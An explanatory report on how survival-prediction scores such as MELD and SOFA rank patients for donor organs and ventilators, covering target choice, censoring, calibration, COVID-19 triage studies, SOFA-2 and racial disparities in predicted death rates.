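# Algorithms that predict survival and allocate ventilators and donor organs: reliability and fairness

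## What a triage score predicts and how it ranks patients

Hospitals and transplant services compute triage scores for their patients when a treatment cannot reach everyone who needs it. Ventilators can run short in an epidemic, and donor organs are always short. In the United Kingdom, 8,280 people were on the active transplant waiting list at the end of March 2026, and 4,602 transplants took place over the preceding year (NHSBT, 2026). US surgeons performed a record 49,064 transplants in 2025, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). But more than 100,000 people are on the US waiting list and thousands die waiting every year, as The Independent's *Public mistrust linked to drop in deceased donor organ donations* (2026) reported.

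When a liver or ventilator becomes available and several patients need it, a triage score ranks them. Staff enter data such as each patient's blood test results, age and diagnosis, and sometimes facts about the donor, and a formula turns these into a number. Under strict ranking, the patient with the best number always gets the offer, whereas a weighted lottery would only give that patient a higher chance of getting it.

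Two equally accurate scores can lead to different patients being chosen if one predicts who will die soon and the other who will live long.

### Five quantities and three patients

Fix a period, say one year. Write S₀ for a patient's chance of being alive at the end of it without the treatment, and S₁ for the chance with it. Write L for the further years the patient can expect after that if still alive, and q for a weight between 0 and 1 that stands for the quality of those years. A score can then rank patients by any of these:

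- Urgency, the predicted risk of dying soon without the treatment: 1 − S₀.
- Survival with treatment: S₁.
- Survival benefit, the difference the treatment makes: S₁ − S₀.
- Life-years gained: (S₁ − S₀) × L.
- Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) gained: (S₁ − S₀) × L × q.

The formulas for life-years and QALYs leave out time lived within the first year and use the same L for survivors with or without treatment. If treatment also changes how long survivors live, the gain in life-years is S₁L₁ − S₀L₀, where L₁ is the value with treatment and L₀ the value without it.

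NICE, the institute that advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth paying for, equates one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) with one year of life in perfect health. To count QALYs, analysts estimate how many years a patient has left after a treatment and multiply each year by its quality score. One way to get the scores is to ask people how many years in full health they would accept in place of ten years in a worse state. An answer of eight years gives that state a score of 0.8. People disagree fiercely about whether these scores should ever decide between two patients, mostly because of how they affect disabled people.

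Three hypothetical patients need the same organ. Patient A has a 10% chance of surviving the year without it and an 80% chance with it, and can expect 8 more years if they survive the year. Patient B has chances of 60% and 90%, and can expect 45 more years. Patient C has chances of 30% and 95%, and can expect 30 more years. The scoring rule gives A and B a quality weight of 1, but gives C a weight of 0.6 because of a disability.

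| Quantity | A | B | C | Who gets the organ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 90% | 40% | 70% | A |
| Survival with treatment | 80% | 90% | 95% | C |
| One-year survival benefit | 70 points | 30 points | 65 points | A |
| Life-years gained | 5.6 | 13.5 | 19.5 | C |
| QALYs gained | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.7 | B |

Each patient ranks first in at least one row, even though the predictions are the same in every row. B ranks last on urgency and first on QALYs. C keeps the organ only if the weight is above about 0.69, and below that it goes to B.

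The same conflict arises on real waiting lists. NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved* calculates that the average gain per recipient could reach 13.8 years if kidneys went to the patients whose lives they would extend the most. But those patients would be relatively healthy, and would have outlived many others on the list without a transplant. Ranking by urgency has the opposite drawback. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of medical staff, patients and students, points out that the most urgent patients are extremely ill by the time an organ arrives, which often shortens their survival afterwards.

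Some proposals combine the quantities. *Balancing Outcome vs. Urgency in Modern Liver Transplantation* multiplies a patient's chance of surviving one year with a new liver by the risk of dying within three months without one. Applying the same multiplication to the invented one-year figures gives A 0.72, C 0.67 and B 0.36, the same order as survival benefit. The two rankings can differ when an operation is riskier than waiting, because the survival benefit, S₁ − S₀, is then negative, while the product cannot fall below zero and still gives the patient some priority.

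Ranking patients for ventilators is often simpler. A patient who cannot breathe unaided will nearly always die soon without the machine, so survival without treatment (S₀) is close to zero for every candidate. Candidates then barely differ in urgency, and survival benefit is about equal to survival with treatment.

### Time horizons

Any score that counts survival must stop counting at some time horizon, such as 90 days or five years, and life beyond that point adds nothing to the score.

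Limiting how many future years count can change the ranking. Suppose the rule in the example counts only the first five of each patient's further years. All three patients have more than five, so L becomes 5 for everyone, and the gains fall to 3.5 years for A, 3.25 for C and 1.5 for B. A now ranks first instead of C, and B, with 45 further years, drops from second to last.

There are practical reasons to predict survival over only a short period. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, explains that few patients remain under observation near the end of a study, so survival estimates for that period often have wide margins of error.

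Within a horizon, a score can count time lived as well as who is alive at the end. Draw a curve of the share of patients still alive at each moment. The area under the curve up to the horizon is the average time lived within it, which statisticians call the restricted mean survival time; Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend it for reporting clinical trials. Survival benefit up to a horizon τ is then the area between two such curves, one with the treatment and one without:

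benefit(τ) = ∫₀^τ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues (2023), in *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, calculated the survival benefit over five years for US liver recipients. They grouped patients by their score on the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD), which measures urgency mainly from blood tests. For the later years, they used a version that includes sodium. A patient without liver cancer and with a score of 22 could expect to live about two of the next five years without a transplant and about four with one, a benefit of about two years. The average benefit was 3.38 years at scores of 35 to 40 and −0.12 years at scores of 6 to 9, which means that the 539 people in the lowest group would, on average, have lived slightly longer over the five years without the operation.

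### Fitting a survival model, and the patients who vanish from view

The predictions come from records of past patients. Analysts collect what doctors knew about each one at the start, along with how long that person lived, and look for the combination of facts that best accounts for the deaths. The standard tool is the Cox model. It works with the hazard, the rate at which patients who are still alive at a given moment die, and it assumes that each fact about a patient multiplies the hazard by a constant:

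hazard(t) = baseline(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the patient's measurements and the b's are the weights. At each death in the records, the fitting procedure compares the patient who died with everyone still under observation at that moment. It chooses the weights that make the observed order of deaths most probable.

For ranking, only the weighted sum matters, and that sum can be very short. de Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2024), in *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*, give the version of MELD that Eurotransplant, the organ exchange for Germany, the Netherlands and several of their neighbours, was using at the time:

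MELD = 6.43 + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 ln(INR)

The MELD score uses three blood tests to estimate a liver patient's risk of dying within 90 days. Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises as the liver fails, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL, a bilirubin of 5.0 mg/dL and an INR of 1.5 scores about 24.

Survival is hard to estimate because patient records are often incomplete. Some patients are still alive when the study closes, some move away, and many on a transplant list receive a transplant, after which nobody can observe when they would have died without it. Statisticians call this censoring. Data from censored patients is still useful up to the point when observation ends. For example, suppose 100 people are waiting and 10 die in the first month. Then 30 of the remaining 90 get transplants, and 6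 of the 60 still waiting die in the second month. The standard estimate of two-month survival without a transplant multiplies the monthly survival rates, 90/100 × 54/60, to get 81%.

That estimate is sound only if the 30 who left had the same prospects as the 60 who stayed. On a list that puts the sickest first, the 30 had worse prospects. If 15 of the 30 would have died in the second month, true survival without transplants is 69%, and the estimate makes waiting look much safer than it is.

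The problem is substantial in practice. De Ferrante and colleagues took weekly snapshots of the Eurotransplant liver list. In the development data, among records with the highest MELD scores (36 to 40), about 47% ended within 90 days in death or removal as too sick, and about 48% in a transplant. They corrected for this by giving extra weight to patients who stayed on the list but resembled those who left it. The correction raised estimated 90-day death risks by about 10 percentage points but hardly improved the order in which the score ranked patients.

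### The target variable

The target variable is the outcome a model is built to predict, and it may differ from the outcome its designers care about. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the target often matters more for fairness than the inputs do. Public descriptions of a score tend to focus on the inputs, such as whether they include age or race.

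In *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants*, Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues (2026) trained models on 111,518 US transplants to predict how long the kidney would last. If a recipient died with the kidney still working, they counted the case as censored, not as a failure. That is reasonable for studying kidneys, but a score used for allocation could predict a long life for the kidney without reflecting that the patient is predicted to die much sooner.

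This kind of mismatch can also disadvantage one group. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revisits a US algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The predictions matched actual costs about equally well across racial groups. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the score understated how sick Black patients were.

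### Ranking well and being right

Researchers usually report a score's accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the score assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A similar measure for survival times, the concordance index, measures how often the score puts pairs of patients in the right order.

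Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed death rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk of death will die. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a cancer model. Dividing all of the model's predicted risks by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then be given a risk of about 1%.

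A score can also be wrong about only one group. Suppose 400 patients need intensive care, half from group X and half from group Y. Each group has 100 mildly ill patients, of whom 10 die, and 100 gravely ill patients, of whom 90 die. The score correctly assigns a 90% risk of death to every gravely ill patient. It also correctly assigns a 10% risk to mildly ill patients in group X, but it assigns 30% to those in group Y.

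The AUROC is 0.90 within X, within Y and for all 400 patients together, the same as for a fully correct score. The errors cancel because the mild Y patients who died are now ranked as higher risk than mild X survivors, while the mild X patients who died are ranked as lower risk than just as many mild Y survivors. Yet if ventilators go to the patients with the best predicted survival, every mild case in X comes before every mild case in Y, even though their real chances of survival are identical.

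Miscalibration on this scale occurs in scores that are in use. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the well-calibrated formula selects 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other selects 206. Modenesi and colleagues examined APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to benchmark their death rates. In a low-risk group containing half of the stays they tested, predicted mortality was more than twice actual mortality.

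Such errors especially affect survival benefit because it is the difference between two predictions. In the example, A ranks above C because A's predicted benefit is 70 percentage points and C's is 65. If C's real chance of surviving untreated is 24% rather than the predicted 30%, C's true benefit is 71 points, and C should have received the organ by the score's own standard. The two predictions are also rarely equally good. In Goudsmit and colleagues' liver data, the model of survival without a transplant had an AUROC of 0.86. The model of survival after a transplant had an AUROC of 0.62, although its calibration was excellent.

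A model can also have a high concordance index and still choose the wrong patient. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation*, imagine 100 candidates for one heart and a model that orders 99 of them perfectly but puts the candidate who would gain least at the top. That candidate gets the heart, yet the concordance index is 0.98 because only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order. Real models of survival after a heart transplant reach about 0.6.

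### Mostly short formulas

Most of the scores now in use are not AI in the modern sense. MELD is a formula with three logarithms and four constants. The SOFA score, which many ventilator protocols use, adds up points for failure in six organ systems. The UK's liver score is more elaborate, with 28 variables about donor and recipient, but it still consists of regression models. Narayanan and colleagues do call it AI, because its weights come from data and no doctor or patient could follow the calculation in their head.

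Matsuura and colleagues write that the use of machine learning in kidney allocation is still limited. They also tested whether more complex models are better at predicting whose kidney will last longer, using pairs of patients who received kidneys from the same donor. Five models, from a linear one to deep neural networks, were each right about 60% of the time.

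## Ventilator triage by the SOFA score: the protocols and how well they predict death

Most US plans for rationing ventilators rank patients by the SOFA score, which a doctor can calculate at the bedside. *Preintubation Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality* (2022) reports that 36 states had crisis standards of care (rules for rationing treatment when demand exceeds supply) that included a method for ranking patients for ventilators. Of these states, 31 used SOFA, including 12 that used nothing else.

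New York's plan was one of the first, and other states copied it. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law wrote the *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), an update of a 2007 draft, for an influenza pandemic as severe as that of 1918. The guidelines are voluntary. Their main goal is to save the most lives, and a life counts as saved if the patient survives the acute illness, whatever the long-term prognosis. Hospitals that follow them therefore rank patients by their chance of surviving the very short term with treatment.

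### One patient's way through New York's plan

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with COVID-19 pneumonia needs a ventilator and the hospital has one left. A doctor first checks for exclusion criteria, which are conditions likely to kill her almost immediately even with full treatment. She has none, so the doctor calculates her SOFA score from her worst readings over the past 24 hours. Each of six organ systems gets 0 to 4 points, and a higher total means a sicker patient.

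| Organ system | Measurement | 1 point | 4 points | Her reading | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in the blood, divided by the oxygen share of the air she breathes | below 400 | below 100, with breathing support | 180, with breathing support | 3 |
| Blood clotting | Platelets, thousands per microlitre | below 150 | below 20 | 130 | 1 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, mg/dL | from 1.2 | above 12 | 0.8 | 0 |
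| Circulation | Blood pressure, and the drugs needed to keep it up | mean pressure below 70 mmHg | high dose of noradrenaline | low dose of noradrenaline | 3 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 13 or 14 | below 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, mg/dL | from 1.2 | above 5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Her total is 8. New York gives the highest priority to patients who score up to 7, intermediate priority to those who score 8 to 11, and no ventilator to those above 11. A lottery breaks ties between adults. She is in the middle tier, so any top-tier patient who needs a ventilator gets it before her. With a platelet count of 150 instead of 130, she would have scored 7 and been in the top tier.

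Suppose nobody in the top tier needs the ventilator and she gets it. Doctors score her again after 48 and 120 hours, this time also considering whether her score is rising or falling. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, describe two ways a patient can then lose the ventilator. Someone who still scores above 7 and is not improving may drop to the lowest tier, where patients are taken off the ventilator. A middle-tier patient can also lose it to a top-tier patient who needs one, and then receives palliative care. If the woman still scores 8 at 48 hours, doctors may take her off the ventilator even though she is no sicker than when she got it. Ethicists generally see no moral difference between withdrawing a ventilator and never offering it, but Grand-Clément and colleagues note that withdrawal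 may distress the staff more.

About 70% of states also count other illnesses, according to *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines* (Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes Colorado's rules, which give priority to patients with fewer points. A SOFA score of 8 adds 2 points and a score of 11 adds 3. Patients also get points from the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a weighted list of chronic diseases. If the woman's diabetes and heart disease added 2 points, she would have 4 and rank behind a man with a SOFA score of 11 and no other illness, who would have 3. Colorado breaks ties first in favour of children, healthcare workers and first responders, then in favour of younger patients, pregnant patients and people who care for the elderly, and finally by lottery. Disability groups objected to several of these features.

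The University of Pittsburgh's model policy (2020) kept every patient eligible, whatever their score, and treated patients in ranked order for as long as beds were free. Hospitals could convert the scores into three colour-coded groups. The similar *Model hospital policy for allocation of ventilators* scores patients from 1 to 8. One part of the score reflects the chance of leaving hospital alive, measured by SOFA or a similar scale, and the other reflects illnesses that limit survival after discharge.

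### How far hospitals applied the plans

Many states were not ready to use their plans when COVID-19 arrived. Romney, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, found 31 state plans. Of these, 18 dealt only with pandemic influenza, and 16 had clear triggers and lines of responsibility.

Several states put crisis standards into effect during the pandemic, according to *540 Burn-Specific Triage Guidelines in State-Based Crisis Standards of Care* (Chrisco, Williams and colleagues, 2022). That allowed hospitals to triage, but it doesn't show that any of them took away or withheld a ventilator because of a SOFA score. Grand-Clément and colleagues wrote in 2021 that hospitals had never used the state guidelines. Their data came from Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, one of the areas hit hardest in the first wave. Montefiore never ran out of ventilators,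 though 253 COVID-19 patients were on them at the peak. It bought ventilators, borrowed some from other states and adapted machines not meant for long use.

Nobody has measured how the plans perform in a real shortage, and an experiment would be unethical. Researchers instead take the records of patients who were treated, work out the scores they would have had, and check who died. Because there was no rationing, these records show what happened to people a triage officer would have turned away.

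### How well the score predicts death

Healio's *SOFA score inadequate for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reported an early and influential study in which Raschke and colleagues scored 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia before they went on ventilators. SOFA predicted their deaths with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone.

Jezmir and colleagues then compared how well three algorithms predicted death in hospital within 28 days. The patients were 2,272 adults at 68 US hospitals who went on a ventilator on their first day in intensive care. New York's tiers had an AUROC of 0.61, the raw SOFA score 0.64, and a slightly modified version of Colorado's rules 0.67. Colorado's rules did better because they also counted patients' other illnesses.

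The largest study of ventilated patients, *Preintubation Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality*, covered 15,122 people in 86 health systems. Adding other illnesses to a model that already included age hardly improved its predictions of death. Including illnesses may have improved predictions in Colorado's case partly because older people have more of them.

Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients at 22 Midwestern hospitals who would have needed life support in a surge, including those on high levels of oxygen or drugs for shock. They built their models on data from hospitals around Chicago and tested them on data from hospitals around St. Louis. In the test data, New York's tiers had an AUROC of 0.51, almost no better than chance.

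Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, asked whether SOFA's weakness at predicting death was specific to COVID-19. They compared 2,648 patients admitted to a Connecticut health system with COVID-19 in 2020 with 75,601 intensive care patients from 2014 and 2015. Age predicted death better than SOFA in the COVID-19 patients, but SOFA was clearly better in the earlier patients.

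| Study and patients | SOFA score | SOFA in tiers | Age | SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healio: 675 ventilated, COVID-19 | 0.59 | – | 0.66 | – |
| Jezmir and colleagues: 2,272 ventilated, COVID-19 | 0.64 | 0.61 | – | – |
| *Preintubation Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality*: 15,122 ventilated, COVID-19 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Hermsen and colleagues: 4,026 on life support, St. Louis area, 90% COVID-19 | 0.54 | 0.51 | – | 0.62 |
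| Sherak and colleagues: 642 in intensive care, COVID-19 | 0.56 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Sherak and colleagues: 75,601 in intensive care, before COVID-19 | 0.74 | – | 0.63 | – |

Fayed, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, found a higher AUROC, 0.883, among 320 COVID-19 patients with severe respiratory distress, but they studied a single hospital. The much larger multi-hospital studies of ventilated patients all found AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.7.

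AUROC averages over all pairs of patients, but a triage officer chooses one patient from a small group. Jezmir and colleagues simulated that choice by drawing random groups of two or five patients from their records, keeping only groups that included both survivors and patients who had died, and checking whether each algorithm picked a survivor.

Under New York's tiers, 94% of the choices among groups of five ended in a tie and went to a lottery. The tiers picked a survivor 61% of the time, mostly by luck. Colorado's rules needed a lottery for 42% of the groups of five and picked a survivor in 70%. Breaking New York's ties with Colorado's age bands raised its success rate to 71%. Many states have since moved away from age as their main tie-breaker, following guidance from the federal health department.

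Leaving age out also makes the score badly calibrated. Among Hermsen and colleagues' St. Louis patients, a model using SOFA alone predicted that 13% of those under 40 would die, but 5% did. It predicted that 14% of those over 80 would die, but 31% did. A SOFA-only plan would therefore give young patients too few ventilators for their actual chances of survival and old patients too many. The model also overestimated deaths among Black patients.

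To correct for age, Hermsen and colleagues proposed a new score:

0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

In the combined score, each decade of age counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. The woman in the example gets 0.26 × 40 + 8 = 18.4. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 12 gets 15.1, and so has a lower predicted risk of death. Yet New York would refuse the 30-year-old a ventilator and put the woman in the middle tier. The combined score was well calibrated overall in the test data, but its AUROC was still only 0.62.

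Refusing treatment to patients who score above a cut-off is a stronger step than ranking them, and the evidence for the cut-offs is also weak. Ontario's influenza plan, like New York's, marks patients blue if they are to get only palliative care. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*, a review of triage protocols, found that between 27% and 75% of the patients who met Ontario's blue criteria survived, depending on the study. Among Sherak and colleagues' COVID-19 patients, many of whom were never in intensive care, survival fell below 50% only at SOFA scores of 12 or more. Many state guidelines use a threshold of 6, and a third of the patients in that study who scored 6 or more died.

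### Why a description of organ failure ranks individuals poorly

A European working group developed SOFA in 1994 to track organ failure in patients with sepsis. In a passage that Sherak and colleagues quote, the group wrote that the score was "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications". Each organ can add up to four points, whether or not its failure is deadlier than another's.

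The patients in a ventilator queue are also more alike than intensive care patients in general. A general unit holds people recovering from routine surgery as well as people close to death, so many pairs of patients are easy to rank correctly with a score. Everyone in the queue has failing lungs. The mean SOFA score of the Montefiore patients was only 3.7 when they went on ventilators.

Grouping SOFA scores into tiers removes much of the remaining variation. In Hermsen and colleagues' St. Louis data, 77% of the periods on life support began with a score in New York's top tier and under 2% in the lowest, so the tiers gave most patients the same priority. Jezmir and colleagues found that grouping scores in twos or threes hardly changed the AUROC, although the wide bands in New York's plan produced far more ties.

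Some have suggested that SOFA predicts death poorly in COVID-19 because the disease damages few organs, which would keep the scores close together. Sherak and colleagues found that scores had the same standard deviation, 2.7, in both of their groups. But three-quarters of their COVID-19 patients were not in intensive care, so the explanation could still hold among patients who all need ventilators.

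Even a perfectly calibrated score would lead to many wrong individual choices. Suppose patients with low scores have a 30% risk of death on a ventilator, patients with high scores have a 45% risk, and a doctor with one ventilator always gives it to the low-scoring patient. In 31.5% of all pairs (0.70 × 0.45), the chosen patient would survive on the ventilator and the other would not, while in 16.5% (0.30 × 0.55) the reverse is true. So when only one of the two would survive on the ventilator, the doctor picks the wrong patient about a third of the time. The policy still saves more lives than picking at random, but the score gives little reason to be confident about any particular patient.

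Timing also matters, because on the day a patient goes on a ventilator, nobody knows how they will respond to it. Scores that use more information do not solve this problem. APACHE IVa uses 145 variables and has outperformed other general scores, but *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* points out that it relies on data from admission, which may be days before the patient needs a ventilator.

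### Simulated shortages and a better rule

A score with a poor AUROC could still save lives if doctors used it only for the clearest cases. To test this, Grand-Clément and colleagues used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at Montefiore between March and May 2020 to simulate ventilator shortages. Of these patients, 543 died, even though there was a ventilator for everyone.

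The researchers wanted a rule that staff could follow under pressure and the public could debate, so they looked for decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions. They first modelled each patient's illness as a Markov decision process, in which someone chooses an action at each decision point and the patient moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. They used New York's decision points, which were the start, 48 hours and 120 hours. The state was the patient's SOFA score and whether it had risen or fallen, and the choice was whether to give or continue ventilation or to exclude the patient. The probabilities came from the Montefiore records.

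Tracking every patient and every ventilator together would have made the calculation intractable. The model therefore follows one patient at a time and represents the shortage through costs:

- A death costs 100 and a survival costs 1.
- The cost rises by 10% for each further period on the ventilator.
- If doctors exclude the patient, the cost of a death is divided by 1.5 and the cost of a survival is multiplied by 1.5.

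The third rule makes exclusion worthwhile for some patients. A death after exclusion at the start carries a penalty of 100/1.5, or about 67. If exclusion means certain death, it has the lower expected penalty when the risk of dying on the ventilator is above roughly two-thirds, or somewhat less for patients likely to need the machine for a long time. The researchers chose these penalties, but the results were stable over a wide range of values. To find a good triage rule, their algorithm works backwards from the last decision, allowing only small decision trees at each step.

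The tree based on SOFA alone excludes patients who score 11 or more at the start, or 10 or more at the later checks. The woman with a score of 8 would keep her ventilator after 48 hours whether or not she had improved.

Grand-Clément and colleagues then replayed the spring of 2020 with fewer ventilators. They drew patients at random from the records in two-hour steps, gave out machines in order of arrival until none were left, and then applied the rule they were testing. In the main results, excluded patients had a 99% chance of dying from the exclusion. With 180 ventilators, the average number of deaths was:

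| Rule | Deaths | Above the 543 without a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York's guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Decision tree using SOFA | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best SOFA policy without the limit to simple trees | 568.5 | 25.5 |

New York's guidelines saved two or three lives compared with giving ventilators to whoever came first. The simple tree saved about nine more. At the start, New York's guidelines did worse than chance at identifying patients whom a ventilator could not help. Over 40% of the patients they excluded had actually survived, compared with 32.7% of all patients. At the later checks, the guidelines excluded patients with poorer prospects. Every rule in the study was better at predicting which patients would die after they had spent two days on a ventilator than before.

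The researchers think New York's rules exclude too many people and reassess patients at the wrong times for COVID-19. Average SOFA scores were 6.3 after 48 hours and 5.9 after 120 hours, so it was quite typical for a patient not to be improving at those points. They also think that if a plan saves hardly any more lives than first come, first served, taking a patient off a ventilator against their will may not be ethically justified.

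Adding age to the tree increased the number of deaths, which is surprising given the studies in which age predicted death better than SOFA. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest that age may be a poor predictor of death from COVID-19, but this is hard to accept because the survivors in their data were significantly younger than those who died. They also suggest, more convincingly, that each added variable divides the 807 patients into smaller groups, which makes the probabilities less reliable. The tree that used age excluded more patients, about 234 on average, compared with 192 for the tree using SOFA alone.

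The small sample also limits the main finding. The researchers tested the tree on patients from the same records they had used to build it, which tends to overstate a rule's accuracy. They warn that the tree would need new data for any other disease. In a new epidemic, those data become available only after the first wave of patients, when a hospital may already have had to ration.

### When a prediction makes itself come true

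All these studies depend on patients having been treated whatever their score. Once doctors act on a score, their decisions change the data. Suppose 100 patients score above 11, and 40 of them would survive on a ventilator. If a hospital refuses them all and they die, its records will show a death rate of 100% for such scores instead of 60%, with no sign that 40 of the patients could have lived. An analyst who later checks the score against those records will find it more accurate, and may recommend applying it more strictly.

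The same can happen with a single patient. If doctors remove the woman's ventilator after 48 hours because her score has not improved, she will probably die, and her record will show a death following an unchanged score of 8. No one can then observe whether she would have survived with continued treatment, just as no one can observe when a transplant recipient would have died without the transplant.

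This can happen without a formal protocol, because doctors see the same failing organs that SOFA measures and may advise a family to stop treatment because of them. Hermsen and colleagues counted a transfer to hospice as a death, and Raschke and colleagues reported deaths and hospice discharges together. Jezmir and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for changes in palliative care or for how the pandemic affected doctors' decisions about whom to put on a ventilator. If high scores led some doctors to stop treatment earlier, SOFA's true accuracy is even lower than the published figures. The same effect may make age look like a better predictor than it is. Doctors and families may stop treatment sooner for an 85-year-old than for a 40-year-old with the same chances, which would explain part of age's advantage over SOFA.

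Researchers can reduce the problem by recording which deaths followed a decision to withdraw treatment and analysing them separately. A hospital that rationed ventilators could learn more by continuing to treat some patients with poor scores, chosen, for example, by lottery.

### SOFA-2

In October 2025 Ranzani, Singer and an international group of colleagues published the first revision of SOFA in almost 30 years, in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*. They combined the views of 60 experts with data on 3.34 million patients in 1,319 intensive care units across nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the 0 to 24 scale. It adds drugs and organ-support machines that doctors rarely or never used in the 1990s and allows substitutes for some tests. If staff have no arterial blood sample, for example, they can estimate lung function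 from a fingertip oxygen reading. The group considered adding the gut and the immune system but lacked the evidence.

Many thresholds changed, including the cut-offs for the lungs, which moved from 400, 300, 200 and 100 to 300, 225, 150 and 75. A patient now needs a bilirubin of 3 mg/dL instead of 2 to score two points for the liver.

SOFA-2 predicted death in intensive care only slightly better than the old score, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.77, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. The group put describing organ failure accurately ahead of predicting deaths when the two aims conflicted. Both figures come from general intensive care populations in which 8.1% of patients died. The old score did about as well in Sherak and colleagues' general patients but much worse among people with COVID-19, so 0.79 is a poor guide to how SOFA-2 would perform in ventilator triage.

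It is unclear whether any state has adopted SOFA-2 for triage. A state that switched could not simply keep its old tiers. The woman's lung reading of 180 scores 3 points under the old thresholds and 2 under the new ones. That change alone would lower her total from 8 to 7 and move her from New York's middle tier to the top one, with no change in her condition. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* notes that earlier work had compared the overall distributions of the two scores but had not tracked how individual patients' scores changed. A state would need that patient-level information to set new cut-offs.

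## Race and the SOFA score

The SOFA score does not include race, and the same organ failure adds the same points for everyone. It could still disadvantage Black patients in two ways. First, the score overstates their risk of death if they die less often than white patients with the same score. Second, even if the score predicts their risk accurately, more of them may be gravely ill because of poorer health or poorer care before they reached hospital. A better score could correct only the first problem.

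### Death rates at the same score

Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, studied Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation of triage, 81.6% of Black patients fell into lower-priority tiers. Based on their real risk of death, 9.4% of all Black patients, or about one in nine of those placed lower, should have been in the top tier.

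Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, used the records of 95,549 intensive care patients at 118 US hospitals from 2014 and 2015. They sorted the patients into the tiers of three triage plans and compared Black and white patients' odds of death (the number who died divided by the number who survived) within each tier. An odds ratio below 1 means that Black patients had lower odds of death than white patients in the same tier at the same hospital.

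| Plan and tier | SOFA scores | White patients who died | Black patients who died | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, highest priority | 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 0.65 |
| Pennsylvania, lowest | 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% | 0.78 |
| New York, highest | 0–7 | 5.1% | 4.0% | 0.70 |
| New York, lowest | 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% | 0.79 |
| Maryland, highest | 0–8 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 0.73 |
| Maryland, lowest | 15 or more | 68.6% | 60.6% | 0.65 |

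SOFA overstated Black patients' risk at some scores but not at others. Among patients who scored 9 to 11, 26.2% of Black patients and 23.8% of white patients died, although that difference could be due to chance. The paper's summary figure, 2% lower odds of death for Black patients than for white patients with the same score, does not show this variation.

To estimate how many patients the errors would affect, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two SOFA points, the amount needed for those who qualified for treatment to have the same odds of death as the white patients who qualified. If a severe shortage left ventilators only for the top tier, New York's plan would wrongly exclude 9.0% of Black patients, and Pennsylvania's stricter cut-off would wrongly exclude 15.6%. In a milder shortage, when New York's plan refuses only patients who score 12 or more, it would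 wrongly exclude 2.3% of Black patients. These 379 patients make up more than half of the 669 Black patients refused.

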